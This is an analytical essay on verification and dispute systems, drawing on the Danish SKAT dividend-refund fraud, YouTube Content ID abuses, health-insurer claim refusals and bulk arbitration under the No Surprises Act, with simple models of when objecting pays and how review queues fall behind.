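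The seller owed the buyer compensation for the missed dividend, and the custodian issued a note recording the payment. An agent sent this note to SKAT and asked for a refund of dividend tax. But no company had withheld any tax from the compensation payment, so no refund was due. SKAT paid DKK 12.1 billion on the 4,170 claims. On paper, the buyers had agreed to purchase shares worth about DKK 1.9 trillion.

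### One official and up to 80 claims a day

One SKAT official handled well over 90% of the refund claims that arrived on paper forms. He had learned the job from his manager in the mid-1980s. He checked that the applicant had used the right form, that a note recorded a payment linked to a dividend, that the figures matched and that a foreign tax office had certified the applicant's status. An agent also had to enclose a power of attorney. If everything was there, he approved the refund.

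Nobody had trained him in share lending or in selling shares one doesn't own, and his work at SKAT didn't require him to understand either. By 2015 he was processing 70 to 80 claims a day, or about one every six minutes. Baker called the task "mechanistic and unthinking" and found that no other part of SKAT was known to be assessing the claims.

The judgment reproduces figures from SKAT's internal auditors for all refund claims made on these forms.

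| Year | Claims | Paid (DKK million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 6,019 | 223 |
| 2011 | 7,129 | 310 |
| 2012 | 10,302 | 408 |
| 2013 | 12,765 | 1,476 |
| 2014 | 16,374 | 4,131 |
| 2015 | 11,644 (to August) | 6,350 (to June) |

Between 2010 and 2014 the number of claims rose less than threefold, while the money paid rose more than eighteenfold. A manager who planned staffing by the number of claims would have seen the workload grow but missed the much larger rise in payments. The disputed claims alone came to 48.7% of all the tax on Carlsberg's 2014 dividend and 75% of the tax on its 2015 dividend. Baker found no evidence that anyone at SKAT was monitoring such figures.

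Staff had seen a similar warning years before. In 2006 a French company, BT Opera, claimed a refund of DKK 405 million on a dividend from the telephone company TDC. The claim was for 56% of the tax on the whole dividend, although TDC's website showed that another company owned 88.2% of the shares. A legal director wanted to see records of how BT Opera had bought and sold its shares. SKAT paid in August 2007, after months of correspondence and more documents from BT Opera. No witness at the London trial could explain what in those documents had justified the payment.

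SKAT then simplified its form by dropping the requirement that the Danish company certify it had withheld the tax. In February 2012, a few months before the disputed claims began, a colleague of the official wrote that he did not dare put a figure on SKAT's losses from unjustified refunds. The head of the office testified that senior managers had decided to wait for an international scheme for sharing information about shareholders, which produced nothing in those years.

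### Two courts

Jyllands-Posten's *Shah fastholder uskyld i plyndring af Danmarks statskasse* (2026) reports that on 12 December 2024 the Danish criminal court in Glostrup convicted Sanjay Shah, the British founder of Solo Capital, of fraud over the scheme and gave him the maximum sentence of 12 years. The case concerned 3,399 applications and DKK 9.025 billion. The court accepted the prosecution's argument that the documents were fictional and that the companies had neither owned the shares nor paid the tax. Shah has always maintained that he only used a loophole in the law.

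In London, SKAT sued Shah and many others to recover the DKK 12.1 billion. On 2 October 2025 the High Court held that all 4,170 refund claims were invalid under Danish law and that SKAT could have refused every one, but that SKAT had not proved deceit. Baker rejected Shah's evidence that he had believed the claims were valid, and found that Shah had been dishonest in various ways. But to win, SKAT had to show that particular false statements had misled it into paying. Baker found that nobody had made most of the statements SKAT complained of, and that none of them had influenced its payments. He described SKAT's controls as "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent".

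SKAT lost every claim in which the defendant disputed liability. It won a judgment of about DKK 2.45 billion against one company, Syntax GIS, which had not defended the case and may have no assets. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2025) stresses that SKAT's failure to notice a fraud was not why it lost, since carelessness by the victim is no defence to deceit.

The two outcomes can coexist because the courts applied different laws to different evidence, and the High Court treated the foreign decisions as irrelevant. Both outcomes are under appeal. Shah appealed at once, and Denmark's Eastern High Court began hearing his appeal on 10 November 2026. B.T. reports that the court has planned 23 sittings, the last on 1 March 2027 (*Ankesagen mod Sanjay Shah fylder mere end 350.000 sider*, 2026), and should give judgment in May 2027 (*Nyt i Sanjay Shah-sagen*, 2026). SKAT's successor appealed against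 the London judgment in February 2026, and the Court of Appeal will hear the appeal from 9 to 16 March 2027.

SKAT has done better in the United States, where a New York jury awarded it $500 million against other participants. Law360's *Investors Can't Escape Danish Tax Fraud Case, 2nd Circ. Says* reports that an appeals court affirmed that four investors and their pension plans owe $476 million. By the time of the London judgment, SKAT had recovered about DKK 3.6 billion in cash, mostly through settlements. That was about 30% of what it had paid on the disputed claims.

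Gailani and Martin (2025), in *Concealment, dishonesty & exploitation—but no fraud*, treat the London judgment as a reminder of how hard fraud is to prove, even against a dishonest defendant. The judgment also has a lesson for anyone who designs a claim form. SKAT never required applicants to declare that they had owned the shares on the relevant date, and a draft internal report recommended such a declaration only in September 2015. A declaration would not have verified anything, but a false one would have been a plain lie that SKAT could show it had relied on. Requiring one would also have raised a cheat's expected loss, while adding one more signature for an honest pension fund.

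### What verification finds and what it costs

Checking facts takes time, and honest claimants have to wait too. SKAT spent about ten months on the BT Opera claim, when it was supposed to pay refunds within 30 days. A small clinic that waited ten months for its income might have to close. US law requires Medicare to pay quickly. Checking every claim would defeat the aims of speed and good service, which Sparrow accepts as legitimate.

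However, two organisations that checked a random sample properly found far more wrongdoing than routine processing had shown. In 1994 the US tax agency, the IRS, sampled refund requests based on the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers, and sent criminal investigators to test each one. They found that 38.8% of the claims were inflated or entirely unjustified, and 26.1% of the money was going to the wrong people. By the most conservative definition, 19% of the claims were fraudulent. Sparrow reports that officials were briefly tempted to discredit their own study, but then asked Congress for money to deal with the problem.

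Car insurers reviewed 15,000 accident claims from 1992 and found evidence of fraud in 32%. Sparrow wonders whether losses in health care could be as high as 30% to 40%. Neither the insurers' review nor the IRS study can settle that. The IRS chose a tax credit it already suspected, and "evidence of fraud" in a car insurance file is weaker than proof. About half of the bad claims in the IRS sample did not meet its strictest definition of fraud, so some of those people may have misunderstood the rules. Both studies do show that routine processing can miss a great deal, and that an organisation can find out how much by investigating a sample.

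The quality of the investigation matters more than the number of documents collected. The additional documents SKAT obtained from BT Opera came from the claimant's side, whereas the IRS sent its own people to find out the facts.

Sparrow proposes that every claim should face some risk of random review, perhaps as low as 1%, and that the reviewer should always contact someone other than the claimant. For example, the reviewer could ask a clinic's patient whether the X-ray took place. At a 1% rate and two hours per review, an insurer with a million claims a year would need 20,000 hours, or about ten full-time reviewers. The other 99% of claims would go through without delay. Like any random check, this would usually miss a single large false claim.

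SKAT could have chosen which claims to check by their size. The disputed refunds averaged DKK 2.9 million each and took most of the money, though they made up at most about 8% of the claims that arrived from 2012 to August 2015. Verifying ownership abroad is slow, because foreign investors often hold shares through a chain of custodians and their names do not appear in Denmark. But if SKAT had done this only for the largest claims, most applicants would have waited no longer than before. Comparing the refunds on each company's dividend with the tax the company had withheld would have taken even less work. SKAT already had both figures, and the comparison would not have delayed honest claimants.

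## Decisions that stand unless someone objects

The Danish refunds came out of public funds, so no individual lost enough to notice. When a wrong decision would hurt a particular person, an institution can skip verification and let the decision stand unless that person objects. YouTube does this when a company claims a video's advertising income, and health insurers do it when they refuse to pay for an operation.

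A rule that lets decisions stand unless someone objects draws on knowledge that no inspector has. A songwriter, for example, knows at once whether she wrote a song. But the rule corrects only the wrongs that somebody notices and thinks worth contesting.

### The choice to object

Let S be the amount a person recovers by winning a dispute, q the chance of winning, and c the trouble of objecting, with time and worry converted into money. For someone who cares only about money, objecting makes sense when

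qS > c.

Suppose a company falsely claims $2 of someone's income, and the victim has a 90% chance of getting it back by objecting. Objecting is worth $1.80 on average. A victim who values their time at $15 an hour will object only if it takes less than about seven minutes, including the time to find out what happened and read the rules.

Suppose the company makes 100,000 such claims and 1% of the victims object. Even if every one of them wins, the company gives back $2,000 and keeps $198,000. The dispute rate has the same effect here as the checking rate had with the insurer's inspectors. At a 1% dispute rate, cheating is profitable unless the company must return the $2 and also pay a penalty of at least $198, or 99 times its gain, for each dispute it loses. Many systems impose no penalty at all.

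By contrast, the victim of a single false claim for $200,000 would object even if the dispute cost $9,000 in legal fees and the chance of winning were only 5%. So objections tend to catch one large wrong and miss many small ones, while random checks do the reverse.

Sometimes objecting can also make things worse. If a person who loses the dispute suffers a further loss L, the condition becomes

qS > c + (1 − q)L.

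A sensible person won't object if doing so carries a 90% chance of recovering $20 and a 10% chance of losing $300, even if it takes no time.

### A claim on YouTube, step by step

YouTube's Content ID, which searches videos for copyrighted material, is one of the largest systems whose decisions stand unless someone disputes them. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026, preliminary draft) describes how it works. A record company gives YouTube a reference file, such as a recording of a Bach cello suite. The company also lists the countries where it holds the rights and chooses whether YouTube should block matching videos, track them or pay it their advertising income. YouTube does not ask when the copyright expires.

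Software then compares every upload with the reference files. If the software mistakes a cellist's own performance of the suite for the company's recording, it automatically claims her video. In over 90% of cases, the claimant takes the income and the video stays online.

The cellist can dispute the claim, but the dispute goes to the record company that made the claim. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* explains that YouTube cannot determine who owns what. The company has 30 days to release the claim or reinstate it, and if it does nothing, the claim lapses. It can also file a legal request to remove the video. If YouTube finds the request valid, YouTube removes the video and penalizes her channel with a copyright strike.

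If the company reinstates the claim, she may be able to appeal, though some users must first verify their identity or otherwise qualify. The company then has seven days to respond, according to YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim*. This time it must either drop the claim or file the removal request, which could give her a strike. She can answer a removal with a counter notification, a legal demand to restore the video. The company then has ten business days to show that it has gone to court. YouTube holds the advertising income during a dispute and then pays it to the winner.

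The party that profits from the claim therefore makes the first decision, which saves YouTube a lot of work. In 2025 YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 claims, 14% more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes. At an assumed ten minutes per dispute, YouTube's own staff would need about 2.1 million hours a year to review them all, or more than a thousand full-time jobs.

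The claims came from only 4,454 rights holders, an average of about 560,000 each. A claimant prepares one file and the software makes the claims, while every uploader has to object separately. According to YouTube's transparency report for the second half of 2023, one invalid file can affect thousands of videos. In one case it describes, a news channel submitted public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover and ended up making claims against other channels that used it, including NASA's own. YouTube has a team that looks for invalid files, and removing one releases every claim based on it.

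The same report follows claims through each stage.

| Stage, July–December 2023 | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims | 1,016,137,305 |
| Disputes | 4,180,335 |
| Disputes the uploader lost | 1,405,147 |
| Appeals | 179,008 |
| Appeals the uploader lost | 81,833 |
| Lost appeals that ended in removal | 13,486 |
| Counter notifications | 2,996 |

Of the uploaders who lost a dispute, 94% did not appeal. (The 179,008 appeals include 94,343 from uploaders who could skip the first stage because a claimant had blocked their videos.) Those who appealed won 54% of the time, rising to 75% by 2025. Some who gave up presumably knew they had no case, but others may have had a good case and been unwilling to risk a strike.

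Winning a dispute doesn't prove that the claim was false, because YouTube counts a dispute as successful whenever the claimant lets the deadline pass. A claimant, too, may decide that a video earning $2 isn't worth an argument. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small study by Berkowitz in which claimants released eight of 29 disputed claims and let the other 21 lapse.

### MediaMuv's 50,000 songs

Jose Teran and Webster Batista, who worked on the fringes of the music business in Phoenix, Arizona, collected YouTube royalties for nearly five years on songs that belonged to other people. They looked for Latin American music that earned nothing on YouTube because nobody had claimed it, and claimed it for their company, MediaMuv. At one point they had five to eight people using software to find more unclaimed songs, according to TorrentFreak's *U.S. Seeks 70-Month Prison Sentence for YouTube Content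 ID Scammer*.

YouTube limits access to Content ID to prevent this kind of abuse. But approved companies can make claims on behalf of others, and in spring 2017 MediaMuv signed an agreement with one of them, AdRev. According to Billboard's investigation, which Radio X (2022) republished, AdRev then asked YouTube to confirm MediaMuv's claims in bulk because entering tens of thousands of songs one at a time was too much work. Billboard also reports that in July Batista sent AdRev and YouTube three forged contracts with companies that supposedly managed artists.

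The first objection came within weeks. In May 2017, a manager at another rights company, whom Billboard calls Gabriel, noticed a false claim on a client's song. Songs with similar titles often get mixed up on YouTube, so he assumed it was an honest error. He then found hundreds more. He wrote to YouTube, which thanked him and said it would help look into it. He also wrote repeatedly to AdRev, which promised each time to correct the claim and pay back the money. AdRev's president, Noah Becker, called the false claims "clerical errors".

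So MediaMuv lost nothing by being caught except the income from the song in question. AdRev also had a reason not to press the matter. Companies like it usually keep 10% to 25% of what they collect, which would have come to more than $2.3 million from MediaMuv, according to a later report from Radio X (2022). (Nobody had accused AdRev or YouTube of wrongdoing when Billboard published its investigation.)

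In March 2018 Becker told Gabriel that, given how much music MediaMuv handled compared with the number of problems, "we feel pretty comfortable". But MediaMuv had deliberately picked songs whose owners were not watching, so the fraud was bound to produce a low rate of complaints. Becker's reasoning would have been reasonable if the errors had been honest.

Some of the sums were large enough to fight over. The 50,000 songs brought in an average of about $470 each, but TorrentFreak (2021) reported that the indictment listed one artist who should have received $132,702. The group Samuray lost about $65,000. Its manager, Edgar Rueda, had no access to the system that displays claims and told Billboard, "we didn't even know there was money there". In the model's terms, qS was far larger than c, but someone who doesn't know about a claim can't compare the two.

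The IRS eventually brought the fraud to court. It was investigating by August 2019, though it is unclear why, and a grand jury indicted the two men in November 2021. Both pleaded guilty. *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, 2023) reports that they took about $23.4 million and that Teran was sentenced to 70 months in prison. Batista received 46 months.

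Even then, most of the money went unclaimed. Prosecutors invited victims to come forward, and about 800 artists did, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*. The court ordered the two men to repay $3,365,352.85, about a seventh of what they had taken.

### Notices that silence people

Some people make false copyright claims to get a video removed. Anyone who owns a copyright can request a removal through YouTube's public web form, and in 2025 YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of these requests to be likely false claims of ownership. Abuse was more than ten times as common on the web form as in the tools YouTube restricts to approved users.

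That 6% includes only the abuse that reviewers recognised. In the second half of 2023, they rejected 6.2% of requests as abusive and another 6.5% as invalid for other reasons, such as missing information, and removed the video in 86.3% of cases. The 86.3% includes any false requests that convinced a reviewer, which come to light only if the uploader objects. Uploaders filed counter notifications against 7.5% of web-form removals from that period. YouTube forwarded only about a fifth of all counter notifications to the claimant, because most failed to meet the legal requirements or explain the uploader's right to the material.

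OCCRP's *‘I terminated this channel’* (2026) reports that YouTube removed the channel of Monitori, a Georgian investigative outlet, after three accounts filed false notices against three of its videos. One video showed the luxury handbags of a politician's wife. A reporter posing as a customer wrote to one of the complainants and reached a man who said he worked from India, charged $3,000 to $5,000, and had terminated the channel. When she revealed who she was, he offered to withdraw the notices for $380 a video.

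YouTube restored the channel. Days later Facebook removed Monitori's page over another false claim, then restored it after Monitori objected. Radio Azattyq, the Kazakh service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, temporarily lost its Instagram page in the same way. A news outlet can lose a lot in a few days offline, while the person who paid for the notices risks very little if nobody can trace the notices back to them.

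Several notices against one channel do more damage than the same number spread over different channels. US law protects a platform from liability for its users' infringements only if it has a policy on repeat offenders, so a platform has to treat a series of complaints as grounds for removing a whole account. This works only if the complaints are independent, and one person can send several under different names or pay others to send them.

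Objecting does not always reverse a decision. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) describes a claim against Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. The claimant, Media Nov Records, uploads AI-generated videos to YouTube in bulk and sells a tool that files copyright claims automatically. YouTube took down Shokin's video, gave her a strike and rejected both of her appeals. When a 404 Media reporter emailed Media Nov, it dropped the claim within minutes, saying the video had earned no money and had no views, although it had 125,000 views.

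The EU's Digital Services Act tries to make objections easier and fairer. Users have at least six months to complain to a large platform, for free, about a decision to remove their content, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. They can also go to an independent dispute body for free or for a small fee, though its decisions do not bind the platform. Platforms must temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. In the model, the complaint and dispute rules reduce c and should raise q for people with a good case, while the suspension rule gives false claimants something to lose.

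### When the institution gains from silence

In these cases the platform stood between two parties. A health insurer that refuses a treatment is itself a party, because it keeps the money if the patient does nothing. It also designs the appeal process and usually decides the first appeal.

The clearest figures concern Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans receive their public insurance. These plans often require a doctor to get the insurer's approval before treatment. In 2024 the insurers decided nearly 53 million such requests and refused 4.1 million (7.7%) wholly or in part, according to the American Hospital Association's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by KFF, a health policy research group. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals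 succeeded at least partly.

That is about 470,000 appeals, of which some 380,000 succeeded, and more than 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed. Imagine an insurer that refused requests without reading them and paid whenever someone won an appeal. At these rates, about 91% of its refusals would still stand. Appeals alone would not deter insurers from doing this, but real insurers also face other pressures, since doctors can submit a new request, patients can change plans and regulators can impose fines.

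The other set of figures covers insurance that people buy individually under the Affordable Care Act. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* analyses plans sold on the federal site HealthCare.gov. Its main result, as quoted by the website Likelier, is that consumers appealed fewer than 263,000 of about 85 million refused claims for care from doctors and hospitals in the insurers' networks, or about 0.3%. Insurers upheld 66% of the refusals on appeal, so about a third of the appeals succeeded.

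Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024* quotes AHIP, the insurers' trade group, which attributes the vast majority of denials to incorrect or incomplete paperwork, duplicate claims, unproven treatments, and services the plan does not cover. AHIP adds that patients can always appeal. UnitedHealthcare says it approves 98% of complete claims for eligible members.

The reasons insurers report partly support this. Only 5% of the refusals were for lack of medical necessity and 25% were administrative, according to Becker's *10 ACA insurers with the highest claim denial rates*. A clinic that has sent the same bill twice has no reason to appeal, and one that has used the wrong code can send a corrected bill. But the largest category, at 36%, was "other", and nobody can judge those refusals from the label.

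Incomplete paperwork may also explain some of the successful appeals in Medicare Advantage. If a doctor leaves out a test result and supplies it on appeal, the insurer's first refusal was reasonable given the information it had. Still, the patient may have waited for a treatment she was entitled to, and a patient whose doctor didn't appeal may never have received it.

A low appeal rate also doesn't prove that an insurer has made appealing difficult. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for treatment directly, patients appealed 6.4% of prior authorization refusals in 2022. Many people don't know their appeal rights. MedCity News (2025) reports KFF's finding that only 40% of consumers believe they have a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent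 medical expert.

AI could change this by finding the relevant rule and drafting the letter in a few minutes, which reduces c. Figures through 2024 don't yet show this effect. In Medicare Advantage, the share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.7% in 2023, then was 11.5% in 2024, when chatbots that could write a letter were already common. AI has improved a lot since then. If it tripled the appeal rate, insurers would receive about 1.4 million appeals a year in Medicare Advantage alone, and would need three times as many reviewers to avoid a backlog.

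### What a low dispute rate can show

Operators tend to present rare disputes as a good sign. YouTube writes that although disputes are rare, its process offers "real recourse" to uploaders who believe they are in the right. In 2021, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to YouTube's account of its system, pointing out that unhappy users can't protest by leaving because they have practically nowhere else to go.

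Dispute rates and win rates can only put bounds on the share of decisions that are wrong. Let d be the share of decisions that people dispute and w the share of disputes they win. Even if people win exactly when the decision was wrong, the share of all decisions that are wrong could be anywhere from dw, if every undisputed decision was right, to 1 − d(1 − w), if every undisputed decision was wrong.

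| | Disputed | Won by the objector | Lowest share wrong | Highest share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content ID claims, 2025 | 0.51% | 67% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Medicare Advantage refusals, 2024 | 11.5% | 81% | 9% | 98% |
| HealthCare.gov refusals, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

The true values are surely not close to the upper limits, but we can't tell from the dispute figures alone how far below they are. When errors are honest, people with a strong case are probably more likely to object, so undisputed decisions should be right more often than disputed ones. A strategic claimant can reverse this by choosing victims who won't object. Most of MediaMuv's false claims would have counted as undisputed.

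A low objection rate is stronger evidence of acceptance when everyone affected knows about the decision, has enough at stake to care, and can easily object to someone independent. English parking penalties come fairly close to meeting these conditions, so Dover's rate of 0.1% is some evidence that most motorists there accept their penalties, though some will have paid early to get a discount.

Comparing dispute rates can also suggest where to look. In 2024 uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual Content ID claims but only 0.54% of automatic ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. People may make more mistakes than the software, handle harder cases, or make claims against uploaders who are more willing to dispute them. Someone would have to review a sample of both kinds of claim to find out.

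Arnórsson and colleagues did something similar from the outside in late 2023, when they uploaded 790 private videos of old classical music that nobody should have been able to claim. The compositions were out of copyright, and the recordings had free licences that YouTube's rules exclude from Content ID. Even so, 359 of the videos (45%) received at least one claim. The software usually recognised the right composition, but every claim on a recording named the wrong performance.

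Many of these errors were probably honest, since two good performances of the same Bach suite sound alike. But one claimant, LatinAutorPerf, appeared in 81 of the 417 claims, more than twice as many as any other. Some claims by LatinAutorPerf and its affiliates relied on false information about the composer. One, for example, listed a piece by Haydn as the work of Béla Bartók, who died in 1945. Arnórsson and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with deliberately false claims.

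The 45% doesn't apply to YouTube as a whole, because the researchers chose music that was especially likely to cause trouble. They also tested for the opposite error by uploading 4,000 copyrighted recordings, and Content ID made no claim on 45% of them. It claimed about 90% of the recordings from major labels but a much smaller share of those from independent labels. A dispute rate can't capture these omissions, because uploaders can't dispute a claim that was never made.

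YouTube could measure false copyright claims directly by randomly sampling undisputed claims and asking both sides for evidence, much as the IRS investigated a sample of tax-credit claims. Insurers could likewise sample refusals that nobody appealed, provided the reviewers had no stake in the result.

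## Disputes filed in bulk

Someone who loses $2 to a false copyright claim has little reason to dispute it, but a company with 100,000 such disputes can make it worthwhile by learning the rules once, writing one template and paying staff to file all day. A review system staffed for rare disputes can be overwhelmed when someone makes a business of filing them.

### How a queue falls behind

Suppose a tribunal receives 1,000 disputes a month and decides 1,000. A firm then begins to file 500 more every month. If A disputes arrive each month and reviewers decide D of them in order of arrival, then

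monthly growth of the backlog = A − D

wait for a new dispute = backlog/D.

The tribunal's backlog grows by 500 a month. After a year, 6,000 disputes are waiting, and a new one takes six months to reach a reviewer. The delay affects everyone in the queue, including people who have nothing to do with the firm.

The delay also outlasts its cause. If the firm stops filing, the tribunal again receives exactly as many disputes as it decides, so the 6,000 stay where they are. With 10% more reviewers it would gain 100 a month and need five years to catch up. (The arithmetic is the same for the flags that an AI monitor sends to human reviewers.)

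### Two offers and one arbitrator

The largest recent example is the US system for settling surprise medical bills. Suppose a patient breaks her wrist and goes to a hospital that has agreed prices with her insurer, but the radiologist who reads her X-ray works for a company that hasn't. Until 2022, that company could often charge her for whatever the insurer didn't pay. The No Surprises Act, which Congress passed in 2020, stops this in most cases. She pays what she would have paid a doctor in her insurer's network, and the insurer and the company have to settle the rest between themselves.

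The insurer makes a first payment or refuses to pay. If the radiologist wants more, the two sides have 30 business days to negotiate, after which either can go to a government-certified private arbitration firm. Each side names a price, and the arbitrator must choose one of the two, a format Americans call baseball-style arbitration. In theory a greedy offer loses to a reasonable one, so both sides should move towards the middle.

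Arbitrators consider, among other things, a benchmark known in law as the qualifying payment amount, which is the median price the insurer pays doctors in its network for the same service.

Both sides pay the government an administrative fee, which was $115 per dispute from 2024 and has been $15 since June 2026. The loser also pays the arbitrator, usually $425 to $800 for a single dispute in 2026. If one side fails to make an offer or pay its fees, the other side wins by default.

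### A forecast of 22,000

When federal agencies set up the system, they expected 17,333 disputes a year plus 4,899 from air ambulance companies. *The Substantial Costs Of The No Surprises Act Arbitration Process* (Hoadley and Watts, 2025) reports that the agencies thought the two sides would settle most disagreements during the negotiation period. Doctors, hospitals and other providers filed about 190,000 disputes in the first nine months.

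In 2025 the total was 2,559,375 disputes, or 115 times the forecast. That figure is the sum of the two half-year totals in *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files*, from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the system. Another 1.75 million disputes followed in the first half of 2026.

Most claims still never reach an arbitrator. In an insurers' survey for 2024, providers accepted the first payment on about 76% of claims covered by the Act, 18% were settled by negotiation, and 6% went to arbitration. If the survey is right, the forecast implied a dispute rate of about 0.09%. The forecast repeated the Robinson Crusoe fallacy by treating the dispute rate as fixed, when it depended on what a party could win by filing a dispute.

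The disputes were also far from independent. In *New data, same problem*, a commentary from the Niskanen Center think tank, Mansell and Gallamore (2026) calculate that four companies filed nearly half of the disputes in 2025. HaloMD, whose business is filing disputes for providers, accounted for 19%. The other three were medical groups backed by private equity: Team Health (12%), SCP Health (10%) and Radiology Partners (7%).

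The ranking changes if one counts the medical services in dispute, because a filer can put several into one batch. Hoadley and Watts (2026) report in *Spending On IDR Process Pushes No Surprises Act Costs To More Than...* that Radiology Partners had 30% of the services that arbitrators ruled on in 2025, HaloMD had 27%, up from 1% in 2023, and Team Health had 20%. Many small local practices seem not to use arbitration at all.

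### Why filing pays

Providers won 81% of disputes in 2023, 85% in 2024, 88% in the first half of 2025 and 85% in the second. When they won in 2025, the median award was 4.45 times the benchmark, compared with 1.05 times when insurers won.

The two sides' offers have not converged. A provider who asks for more should run a greater risk of losing, but Hoadley and Watts see no evidence so far that arbitrators consistently reject any amount as too high. In the top tenth of awards in 2025, providers received at least 17 times the benchmark. The median award has risen most in specialties that Congress gave little thought to when it wrote the law.

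| Median award to winning providers, as a multiple of the benchmark | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency departments | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Radiology | 4.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Surgery | 7.1 | 10.1 | 13.6 |
| Neurology | 9.7 | 14.6 | 24.5 |

A provider gains from objecting when qS > c, where q is the chance of winning, S is the extra payment from a win, and c is the expected cost of the dispute. If the insurer has already paid the $200 benchmark for a service and the provider wins the median award of $890, S is $690. With an 85% chance of winning, a dispute brings in about $587 on average. The provider pays a $115 fee and has a 15% chance of owing the arbitrator about $600, which leaves an expected gain of roughly $380.

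Paperwork can use up the rest of the provider's gain. The agencies once estimated that the two sides together spend $857 on each dispute, apart from fees. If the provider bears half of that, it loses about $50 on a single dispute at the old fee but makes about $50 at the new fee of $15.

A company that files in bulk does much better. The average batch in 2023 and 2024 contained five similar services. Five services at $200 each would bring in more than $2,900 on average, for little more paperwork than a single service. A specialist firm can also spread the cost of software and training over thousands of disputes. This may be why a few companies file so many disputes, while a rural practice with one underpaid bill often lets it go.

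Arbitration firms may have their own reasons to favour providers. Providers start 99.9% of disputes and get the first say in which firm hears them. The firm is paid only if it finds the dispute eligible. In the last quarter of 2025, Island Peer Review Organization chose the provider's offer in 99.4% of its disputes, with a median award of six times the benchmark. Medical Evaluators of Texas chose the provider's offer in 54.5%, with a median award of 1.6 times the benchmark. The firms that favoured providers most also received the most cases.

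Providers shopping for generous arbitrators would produce that pattern, but the firms may also have heard different kinds of dispute. The arbitrators' trade group argues that awards are high because patients can't choose their doctor, which gives doctors outside the network more bargaining power. Some arbitrators also blame insurers for sending incomplete evidence. On 4 November 2026 the government refused to recertify two of the 17 firms, Island Peer Review and Network Medical Review, according to CPR's *Feds Drop a Pair of No Surprises Arbitrators*. Parduhn's *CMS ousts 2 No Surprises arbiters as critics question impartiality* (2026) reports that both firms said they could appeal.

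### The $22.4 billion estimate

Hoadley and Watts of Georgetown University estimate that the system cost $22.4 billion from 2022 to 2025, including $16.6 billion in 2025. The total consists of $15.6 billion in awards above the benchmark, $4.2 billion for the parties' paperwork and $2.7 billion in fees.

The largest part is money that moved from insurers to providers, so it is income for providers as well as a cost to whoever pays for insurance. Its estimated size also assumes that the benchmark is a fair price. If the fair price were twice the benchmark, the figure for 2025 would fall by about $2.3 billion but still exceed $14 billion. The paperwork figure is $857 multiplied by the number of disputes, and a firm that files thousands of them probably spends less on each.

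A separate estimate from the Employee Benefit Research Institute, which covers only employers' health plans, is that arbitration added $8.39 billion to what those plans owed in 2025 (Atta, 2026, *No Surprises Act Arbitration Added $8.39B in 2025 Plan Obligations*). The Congressional Budget Office had originally expected the No Surprises Act to lower premiums by up to 1%.

### A shorter queue and more disputes

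At first the system failed as the queue formulas predict. By the end of 2022, after nine months, arbitrators had closed only 29% of the 190,000 disputes, or about 55,000, and 135,000 were still waiting. At that pace, about 6,100 a month, a provider who joined the queue then could have expected to wait about 22 months.

In 2025 arbitrators closed 2,799,243 disputes, about 240,000 more than they received. The median time to a decision fell from 96 days in the third quarter of 2024 to 25 days in the last quarter of 2025. CMS certified more arbitration firms and added automatic checks to the filing form, and everyone involved gained experience. By the end of 2025, arbitrators had resolved 92% of all the disputes ever filed.

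Yet filings rose by 77% that year and kept rising in 2026. Clearing the backlog ended the delays but didn't change the awards that made filing attractive. It may even have encouraged more disputes, because a provider who expects to win $690 would rather have it in one month than in 22. A manager who watched only the backlog would have concluded in 2025 that the system was recovering, even though its cost more than tripled that year.

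### The two sides' accounts

Providers blame insurers. Radiology Partners told Fierce Healthcare, in *Costs tied to No Surprises Act's IDR process hit $22B in 2025*, that the Georgetown estimate leaves out what drives doctors to arbitration. It quoted a federal judge, Thomas Thrash, who found it plausible that one insurer had a "consistent practice of submitting lowball offers". Providers also say that insurers' calculations set the benchmark too low, and some have gone to court over awards that insurers never paid. Team Health wants insurers to participate fully in arbitration so that nobody wins by default.

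The official data only weakly support the point about defaults. In the second half of 2025, defaults made up 17% of decisions, and providers won 90% of them. But providers also won 84% of decisions in which both sides took part, so their overall success rate would have been almost the same without defaults.

The complaint about low offers is harder to judge, because nobody outside the insurers can easily check the benchmark. One test is to compare awards with what insurers paid out-of-network doctors before the Act, as a Brookings analysis cited by Mansell and Gallamore did for 2024. Average awards for emergency care were reasonably close to the old payments, but awards for imaging were 2 to 2.4 times the old payments. Emergency doctors may therefore be using arbitration mostly to recover what they used to earn, but that doesn't explain the imaging awards.

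Insurers say that filers deliberately flood the system with ineligible disputes. The usual reasons for ineligibility are that state law covers the bill or that the filer has not waited 90 days since an earlier decision on a similar one. *The No Surprises Act IDR Process* (Hoadley, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which the insurer Anthem alleges that SCP Health filed 954 disputes in one day, 943 of them ineligible. Anthem nevertheless lost 329 of them. In another suit Anthem alleges that 55% of HaloMD's disputes were ineligible.

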